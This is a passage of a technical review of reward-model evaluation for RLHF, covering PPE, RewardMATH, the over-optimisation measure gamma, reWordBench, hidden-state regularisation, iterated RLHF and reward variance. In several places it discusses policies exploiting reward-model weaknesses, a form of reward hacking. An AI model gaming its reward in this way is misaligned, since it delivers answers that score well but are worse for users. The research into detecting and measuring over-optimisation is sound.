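Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, raises a different objection to the checkable part. If a program can check the answers, a developer can use the result as the reward during training and does not need a reward model for those tasks. Wang also warns that a reward model could be trained on checked answers to the same benchmarks and easily score high. The objection is weaker if the developer treats maths or code as a sample of a reward model's judgement, and the correlation for maths partly supports this.

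The nine reward models in the experiment were chosen partly because they had scored well on the first RewardBench, so the experiment left out the weak models that RewardBench would have identified correctly. The negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the votes therefore doesn't mean that a high score is a bad sign in general. It does suggest that the scores are a poor guide for a developer choosing among models at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

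### Judging a reward model by its weakest category

Frick and colleagues also divided the human pairs into six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs with similar answers. They rescaled the accuracies in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a category with a wide spread of scores would not dominate. Then they tested whether a reward model's low, middle or high category scores best predicted the Arena score of the policy trained with it.

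Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, was about average in maths compared with the other eight reward models in the experiment (0.1 standard deviations above the mean) but poor in coding (1.1 below). Its minimum score over the six categories, −1.1, fits its policy's last-place ranking better than its average of −0.55 does.

For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories were more predictive than those in its stronger ones. The correlation between accuracy and the votes peaked at 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used a low quantile of the category scores. The published accuracies of the nine reward models show the same trend. Their Pearson correlation with the Arena scores is 0.61 for each model's best category, 0.71 for its average and 0.76 for its worst.

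Frick and colleagues propose that a reward model must be reliable in every domain because a policy can exploit a weakness in any of them during training. This explanation fits PPO better than their DPO experiment, in which the reward models never scored answers the policy produced during training. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that is weak in one category mislabels training pairs in that category, and voters notice that the trained model's answers are worse.

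The pattern also depends on the choice of categories. Accuracy on the coding prompts alone has a correlation of 0.79 with the Arena scores, at least as strong as the correlation for the minimum over all six categories. The lowest score on any benchmark with checkable answers was InternLM2-7B-Reward's 44 per cent for programming, yet its policy came third of the nine. Checking for weak categories is easy and sensible, but nine policies are too few to show that the minimum is a better measure than the average.

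### How much nine reward models can prove

In their conclusion, Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with downstream performance, without naming the measure that produced it. Plain accuracy over all the human pairs gives 0.71. The main problem with both figures is that they are based on few reward models.

A confidence interval for a correlation cannot simply extend the same distance on both sides, because no correlation can exceed 1. Fisher's transformation solves this by stretching the scale near the ends:

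z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

If the reward models are a random sample and both quantities are roughly normal, z is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(m − 3) for m reward models. A correlation of r = 0.77 gives z = ½ log(1.77/0.23) = 1.02. With nine reward models, the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41, so the 95 per cent interval for z is 1.02 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval for the correlation of 0.22 to 0.95.

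The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The next table shows how the interval around an observed correlation of 0.77 narrows with more reward models.

| Reward models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.35 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is much smaller than this uncertainty. More votes would have helped little, since random error in the Arena scores accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance among the nine policies. Narrowing the interval would require more reward models, each with its own training run. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would also help, because with one policy per reward model, chance variation in training can't be distinguished from a difference between reward models.

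The interval also assumes that the researchers chose one measure in advance. Frick and colleagues' main charts cover 25 combinations of measure and benchmark for the checkable answers and 49 combinations of measure and category for the human pairs. With nine policies, a measure with no predictive value would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance slightly less than once in a hundred tries. Among 74 independent measures of this kind, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 is about 43 per cent.

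The 74 are far from independent, so that figure overstates the problem. Accuracy was also the obvious candidate before anyone looked at the votes, so the case for it is stronger than the case for the low quantile, which the researchers chose after comparing many quantiles.

Much of the correlation comes from the two related Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy on the human pairs and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation for overall accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85, though removing the best candidates would weaken most correlations. A developer choosing among the other seven by accuracy would pick Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had an accuracy of 62.4 per cent and produced a policy that scored 1176. InternLM2-7B-Reward had an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, but its policy scored 1204.

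Four of the nine people who built PPE (Frick, Li, Jiao and Zhu) were also on the team behind *Athene-Llama3-70B*, a chat model from Nexusflow, which made the Athene reward models. Wang notes this connection and says it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B was trained on data like the benchmark's. Wang also has a stake, because Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), at NVIDIA, made the preference dataset used to train Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the reward model whose policy came last.

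The voting was blind, so the connection could not have influenced users directly. If the Athene models learned from Arena-like votes, they would have had an advantage in pleasing Arena voters. The same training would also have raised their accuracy on PPE. The correlation would partly reflect that reward models do well on the kind of data they were trained on.

The experiment was also favourable to PPE because seven-eighths of the training prompts came from the same pool as the benchmark's human preference pairs, and the final votes came from the same website. Wen and colleagues' results on matching prompts suggest that a company training a medical or legal assistant may find a weaker link between PPE accuracy and its own users' preferences.

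Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be trained on the benchmark. They can replace the human pairs with new Arena votes at any time, and add other benchmarks with checkable answers to the second part. New pairs would reduce direct leakage but would still favour a reward model trained on earlier votes from the same site.

### From DPO to PPO

Frick and colleagues write that they chose 32 answers per prompt partly because this gives "very similar KL-Divergence shifts" to those seen in training methods such as PPO. But best-of-32 moves at most about 2.5 nats from the starting policy, while the PPO policies behind Stiennon and colleagues' main results were 14 and 18 nats away. Best-of-N would need about 3 million answers per prompt to reach 14 nats, and about 180 million to reach 18.

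A PPO run with a strong KL penalty, or one that stops early, can stay near 2.5 nats, so the claim may hold for very light training. The gap in nats also exaggerates how much more PPO optimises than best-of-32, as Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods showed. But a typical answer from a policy at 14 nats is about a million times as likely as it was at the start, while best-of-32 can make an answer at most 32 times as likely. PPO can therefore produce bad answers that were so rare at the start that best-of-32 would hardly ever test them. The DPO experiment does not test for this problem either, because its reward models only ranked answers from the original model.

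Frick and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that cost restricted them to nine reward models, that their results apply to one base model and one training algorithm, and that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues still described the correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of optimised policies as weak. Malik and colleagues later compared benchmark scores with the results of PPO.

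## Tests designed to reveal over-optimisation (2024–2025)

A policy's final quality depends not only on the reward model but also on the training algorithm, its settings and the length of the run, so a benchmark that predicts the results of one run may not predict those of the next. Starting in late 2024, researchers at Yonsei University proposed judging a benchmark by whether it predicts how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before gold reward stops rising. They worked mainly on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer, so disagreement among labellers could not explain a weak correlation.

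### RewardMATH: one right solution against nine wrong ones

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the weakness in RewardBench's maths pairs, where style can reveal the right answer. In those pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones. People skip steps they can do in their heads, so their solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for step-by-step solutions written by a model.

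The RewardMATH benchmark pairs each maths problem with one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human solution, and nine wrong solutions from various models. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. According to *AceMath* (2024), top accuracy exceeds 95 per cent on RewardBench's maths problems, but most reward models get about 30 per cent or less on RewardMATH.

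Part of that fall is due to the longer lists, on which guessing is right 10 per cent of the time instead of 50. But the ranking of the reward models also changed. The table shows four of them in a 2025 follow-up study, in which Kim and colleagues tried both formats on the same problems. The last column gives the share of problems solved when the reward model chose among 64 solutions.

| Reward model | RewardBench format | Rewritten solution against one wrong one | Rewritten solution against nine | Best-of-64 |
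|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 67.5% | 20.5% | 37.8% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 50.6% | 7.0% | 26.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 88.9% | 59.4% | 52.8% |

Oasst-rm's high score in the RewardBench format came from style. Its accuracy fell from 95 to 20 per cent when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions at greater length and the wrong ones stayed the same. GRM-llama3-8B scored 89 per cent in the RewardBench format, but only 26 per cent when Gemma2-27B, a chat model, wrote the wrong solutions.

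*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores barely correlate with them. It also tested ordinary language models as judges by having them rate each solution. Most scored near zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating, which counts as a failure, and only models in the GPT-4 family did better.

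### The degree of over-optimisation

In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues reduced Gao and colleagues' curves to a single number. They took 14 public reward models. Nine score a whole answer, and five are process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 high-school problems. Kim and colleagues then ran best-of-N with each reward model and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the results. The degree of over-optimisation is

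γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and both integrals run from 0 to the largest distance reached. Here f is the gain in gold reward when the gold model itself picks the answers, and g is the gain when the reward model under test picks them. The paper describes the two curves loosely, but its values fit this reading: the gold model gets exactly 0 and the weakest reward models get about 1. Kim and colleagues computed γ twice, once with the strongest of the 14 as the gold model and once with the correctness of the final answer as gold reward.

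Two reward models can have the same γ even if gold reward peaks and then falls with one but keeps rising with the other. Suppose f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x) and the largest distance is 2.4, slightly less than best-of-1,024 reaches. The area under f is 2.42. For one reward model, g(x) = x(0.8 − 0.25x), so gold reward peaks at a distance of 1.6, which takes about 34 answers, and then falls. For the other, g(x) = x(0.5 − 0.0625x), so gold reward rises more slowly at first but keeps rising up to a distance of 2.4. The area under g is 1.15 for both, so both have a γ of 1.27/2.42, or 0.52.

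γ measures the share of the possible gain that the developer loses, averaged over the whole range. It is therefore a form of policy regret, and it doesn't separate a reward model that over-optimises from one that is merely weak. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and correctness as gold reward, γ and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 have an r² (the squared Pearson correlation, which ignores sign) of 0.99. The two are almost the same measurement, so their agreement is no evidence that γ predicts anything else.

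The more demanding tests of γ used new problems and PPO. On maths questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, γ still had an r² of 0.89 with best-of-64 accuracy. Its r² with the accuracy of PPO-trained policies was about 0.75, across the ten reward models that Kim and colleagues had the resources to train with. But those ten policies all solved between 26.0 and 30.2 per cent of MATH500, a range of only 21 problems, whereas best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26.2 to 56.2 per cent.

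### Sixteen ways to build a test

Computing γ for one reward model means scoring about half a million answers, while a test using ten answers to each of the 500 problems would need only 5,000 scores. Kim and colleagues therefore tried 16 test designs that require less scoring, to see which correlated best with γ. The table shows six of them, with r² values for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The last two columns are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

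| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench) | Pair | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles (RM-Bench) | Average of pairs | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Pair | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
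| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models (as in RewardMATH) | All or nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All or nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The right and wrong answers must resemble each other in everything except correctness, and changing only one side helps little. Rewriting the human solutions while keeping GPT-4's wrong answers raised the r² with γ from 0.03 to 0.18. Keeping the human solutions but drawing the wrong answers from random models raised it to 0.25. Making both changes raised it to 0.82.

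The wrong answers should also come from many models. When one model supplied them all, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model, so a benchmark's designers could get a good or bad test by luck. When the wrong answers came from randomly chosen models, two separate random selections gave almost the same result.

More comparisons per problem also helped, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for longer lists, but only if the answers differed in more than style. Scores from comparing a rewritten solution with three wrong answers from different models had an r² of 0.92 with γ. When the three were the same wrong answer in different styles, r² was 0.21.

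These correlations are more robust than those from PPE. Two process reward models chose far better answers than the other 12 reward models, and such outliers alone can produce a high correlation. Without them, the RewardMATH format still has an r² of 0.88 with best-of-64 accuracy. A developer using the RewardBench format would have picked ArmoRM, whose PPO policy ranked eighth of ten, while one using the RewardMATH format would have picked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose policy ranked first.

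Kim and colleagues also tested their design on code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16, using three right and three wrong answers per prompt. On code, it predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench. On safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, but the r² was not statistically significant, and RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. With only nine reward models, a Spearman correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero nearly one time in ten.

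### A warning about the best-correlated test

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark simply because it has the highest correlation with γ. Their example is in the last two rows of the table, which compare two scoring rules on the same answers. All-or-nothing scoring, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one, tracked γ better than the average over pairs, but its r² with the PPO results was lower (0.74 against 0.83). Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law and suggest that best-of-N benefits from precise ranking at the top, whereas PPO needs a stable signal across many answers.

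The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. With ten reward models, the two correlations with PPO (r) are 0.86 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.97) and 0.91 (0.66 to 0.98). The gap shrinks when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the policy, with r² values of 0.78 and 0.82. A simpler explanation than Goodhart's law is that γ comes entirely from best-of-N, so a test tuned to match γ is tuned to best-of-N.

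### Rewording the inputs

All of these designs compare fixed answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewords RewardBench's prompts and answers in ways that preserve their meaning, or at least the correct ranking. A reward model that depends on accidental features of the text should fail this test, and a policy trained with that model could learn to exploit the same features.

The test uses 28 changes of three kinds. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. The rest each target one subject. For Python code, one change adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one, which does not affect what either program does.

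Every correct maths solution in RewardBench puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. They tested ten leading reward models of various types and sizes, and all were brittle. In many cases accuracy fell below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original text no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

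Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the labelled score, r(y) the reward model's score for the answer and r(y′) its score for the paraphrase, the loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))².

With α = 10, a difference of 0.5 between the two scores adds 2.5 to the loss. The table compares this regularised reward model with one trained in the standard way on the same original data.

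| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Regularised, original text | Regularised, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The more artificial changes caused most of the drop in performance. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's performance by 5 to 12 points. But training the regularised model on paraphrases also reduced the drops caused by changes that were not in its training data.

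The standard reward model scored higher than the regularised one in all four RewardBench categories, so a developer using that benchmark would have chosen it. But the regularised model gave better results downstream. Wu and colleagues used each model to choose among 64 answers, and also fine-tuned a policy on answers chosen this way. A judge model preferred the results from the regularised reward model in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

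The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so human votes would be better evidence. Wu and colleagues also compared only a few of their own reward models this way, and did not test whether reWordBench scores predict downstream results across a wide range of candidates. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

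### Extreme scores and hidden states

One possible cause of such brittleness is the Bradley-Terry loss. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the brittleness to the hidden state. This is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a prompt and answer just before the final layer turns it into a score. That layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so doubling every number in the hidden state doubles the score.

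A reward model's training loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores grows, even after the model ranks the pair correctly. Training can widen this gap by making some hidden states much larger than others. Hong and colleagues found that the norms (lengths) of the hidden-state vectors become too widely spread, and they call this the main source of over-optimisation. They use the term for a reward model whose accuracy rises on familiar data and falls on new data. They measured it by testing accuracy on familiar material, on new prompts, on answers from new models, and on new prompts and new models together.

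Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. Scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 incur no penalty because they sum to zero. If the first score jumps to 12, the sum becomes 10, and training pulls the outlier back. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't restrain scores in this way because it depends only on the gaps within pairs.

Reward models trained with the penalty did better in all four settings, and an 8-billion-parameter version gained more than 5 per cent on difficult preference tests. Hong and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. When the reward model had been trained with the penalty, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40 per cent shorter and its win rate was 7 per cent higher. Because the answers were shorter, a judge's bias towards longer answers can't explain the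 higher win rate.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* introduced an earlier method that keeps a reward model's hidden states useful for generating text while the model learns to score. GRM-llama3-8B, from that work, had the fifth-lowest γ of the 14 reward models in Kim and colleagues' comparison with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a respectable result but well behind the best process reward models.

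### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers often collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and reward models of 70 or 160 million. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

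Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats, but this did not happen in later rounds. Training the reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest data was worse. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or weights of successive models gave little advantage over using the latest model alone.

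Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, an over-optimised policy seldom recovered, and average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Continuing was the least successful method in their experiment, but Gao and colleagues had assumed it in their untested formula for retraining in stages.

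Wolf and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of comparing average proxy and gold scores. Averages can hide the few badly overrated answers that optimisation makes more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores. After putting the two sets of scores on a common scale, they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which satisfies

MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

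Here p and p′ are random proxy scores, q and q′ are random gold scores, and the kernel k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart, as in k(a, b) = e^(−(a−b)²/2). The MMD is zero when the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution.

Suppose the gold model gives five answers −1 and five answers 1, while the proxy gives nine answers −1/3 and one answer 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this kernel, the average value is 0.82 within the proxy scores, 0.57 within the gold scores and 0.55 between the two sets, so the MMD is √0.28, or 0.53. Comparing the means would show no difference, although best-of-10 would select the answer with a proxy score of 3, well above any gold score.

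In every round of the experiment, the MMD fell at first and then rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, most sharply in the first round. The rise showed mismatches that were not visible in the average scores. However, the MMD ignores which answer received which score, so a developer would need to check the rankings separately. For example, if the gold model scored five answers 1 and five answers −1, and a proxy reversed every score, the MMD would be zero even though the proxy ranked the worse answers above the better ones.

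## Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly (2025)

Developers usually stop training before a policy stops improving, and most runs make only a few passes over the prompts, so it matters how quickly a reward model raises quality. Accuracy doesn't measure this speed because it depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

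### Reward variance and the flat objective

Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the answers that a given policy is likely to write. For one prompt it is

Var = E[(r(y) − r̄)²] = ½E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy, r is the score and r̄ the average score. An answer that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to the variance, however high its score.

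Reinforcement learning raises the average score by moving probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. If nearly everything the policy writes scores between 0.50 and 0.51, moving probability among those answers can raise the average by at most 0.01. The training objective is then almost flat around the starting policy, and because training takes steps in proportion to the slope, each step hardly changes the policy.

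Razin and colleagues put a limit on the slope by splitting the answers into two groups. Answers that score within a distance c of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, all other answers together have a probability of at most Var/c², so their contribution is at most proportional to Var/c². Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both limits proportional to Var^(1/3). The proof also shows that a slope this small cannot grow quickly during training. The result is a minimum training time:

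t ≥ C/V^(1/3), with C = min(1 − e^(−g/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β)))/(8L²J²).

Here t is the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by g, and V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum answer length, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and J measures how strongly the policy's weights affect its next-word probabilities. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's score. Dividing V by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

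The theorem assumes exact slopes and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the slope from a few sampled answers. J could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. The bound gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their gold rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks all three correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another wrongly ranks A above B but gives C a much higher score than either.

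*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by several of the same researchers, derives a formula for how training changes a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each answer. Training raises or lowers each number at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

| Answer | Probability | Accurate model's score | Push | Inaccurate model's score | Push |
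|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.0030 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0 | −0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0014 | 1 | 0.085 |

The reward variance is 0.000044 for the accurate model and 0.0825 for the inaccurate one, and the inaccurate model pushes the policy towards C about 60 times as hard. The accurate model pushes B up slightly more than C, because the policy writes B four times as often as C. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that a likely but mediocre answer can delay training in this way for an arbitrarily long time.

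The gain in gold reward differs less between the two models than the push towards C does. Multiplying each push by the push that the gold reward itself would give, then adding the results, gives the initial rate of gain. The gold pushes are −0.15, 0.08 and 0.07, so gold reward rises at 0.0007 with the accurate model and 0.0049 with the inaccurate one, about seven times as fast. At those rates, a gain of 0.1 would take about 150 units of time with the accurate model and 20 with the inaccurate one.

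For this kind of policy, the proofs give a minimum time of 2(1 − e^(−g/2))/√Var for each training prompt, with a square root in place of the cube root. This formula gives 15 and 0.34 units, so the bound is correct here but far from tight.

### What this means for leaderboards

Razin and colleagues also proved that, for any starting policy of this simplified kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to reach a given gain in gold reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training reaches it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2 per cent. A more general version of the proof covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it shows that accuracy alone does not determine the speed of training, not that accurate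 reward models generally train slowly.

The other result is that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose answers Y and Z are both good, one reward model scores Y at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for Z. A policy that writes Y a tenth of the time and Z once in a million answers has a reward variance of 0.36 with the first reward model and 0.000004 with the second. It learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. If the two probabilities were swapped, the second reward model would be the better choice.

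A leaderboard gives each reward model one rank for all policies, so it can't be right for both of these policies. In a poster summarising the work, the researchers call benchmarks that evaluate reward models in isolation from the policy "fundamentally limited". The limitation matters most for training. Low variance does no harm in best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. The policy also matters in ways other than variance. Malik and colleagues later found that it helps if the reward model and the policy come from the same base model.

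### The main experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on about 8,300 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. They trained five other reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in how many prompts had pairs of the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's original answers, which came from other models.

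A sixth, artificial reward model used the gold scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the prompts. For those prompts, this kept the ranking of responses the same but almost removed the gaps between their scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
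| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simpler relative of PPO. Here it sampled two answers per prompt and made the higher-scoring one more likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Gold reward rose much more slowly with the artificial reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models raised gold reward faster than training on the gold scores themselves. The lead was larger for Pythia-1B, a smaller model, when its initial fine-tuning used UltraFeedback answers. In that experiment, the five trained reward models had variances of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the gold scores.

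The imperfect reward models lost their lead with longer training, as their policies' gold reward levelled off sooner and in some cases fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also generally reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

The next table shows how well variance and accuracy predicted the gains after one epoch, which covered half the prompts. The figures are Pearson correlations across the six reward models and exclude the run on the gold scores.

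| Experiment | Variance and gain in the training score | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gold gain | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 |

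The paper's main text gives only the first row. The other three, from its appendix, show much weaker results. Variance predicted how fast the training score would rise, but its link with gold reward was weak in all three experiments with the smaller policy. Even the 0.83 correlation has a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.98, because it is based on only six reward models. The average of variance and accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.94, 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. That fits the theory, since raising the training score helps little if the scores are wrong.

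Much of the contrast between variance and accuracy also comes from the artificial reward model. Among the five ordinary reward models in the main experiment, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing those five cannot show which of the two matters. The artificial model is the only one that separates them. It shows that low variance can slow training, but few developers will encounter a reward model that ranks every pair correctly yet gives nearly equal scores to the answers on half the prompts.

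In practice, a reward model's ranking can depend on which answers it is tested on. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate of the five on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark built from other models' answers would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this accuracy profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

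### Four public reward models and six policies

A second experiment used reward models that anyone can download, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. Each was used to train six policies for two epochs, with three runs per policy. The first row of the table lists the RewardBench scores. The other rows show each policy's average gain in gold reward, with the reward variance in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
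|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.108 (0.55) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.274 (0.64) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 (0.32) | 0.105 (0.26) | 0.097 (0.30) | 0.101 (0.34) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 (0.52) | 0.140 (0.42) | 0.131 (0.53) | 0.094 (0.54) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 (0.45) | 0.248 (0.40) | 0.248 (0.47) | 0.243 (0.55) |
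| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 (0.30) | 0.096 (0.25) | 0.091 (0.28) | 0.094 (0.32) |

The best reward model varied with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but among the worst for its Instruct version. However, a developer who went by the top RewardBench score would have chosen GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which gave the largest gain for four of the six policies. For one of those four, its lead was within the variation between runs.

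Variance explains only some of these changes. The four reward models rank in almost the same order by variance for every policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B always has the lowest variance, yet it did best with Pythia-1B. The one swap in the order fits the theory. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B has a higher variance than RM-Tulu-V2-8B only for the two Instruct policies, and it did better with both.

### Rescaling and normalising the scores

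A developer can raise the variance at will by scaling up the scores, since multiplying them all by 50 multiplies their variance by 2,500. In the three-answer example, the accurate reward model's scores become 0, 0.5 and 1, and gold reward then rises about seven times as fast as with the inaccurate model.

That calculation uses the exact slope. Razin and colleagues reply that real training estimates the slope from samples. When the variance is low, the estimate may be mostly noise, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change their results. This may also be because their optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the slopes, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more answers per prompt, or training reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers.

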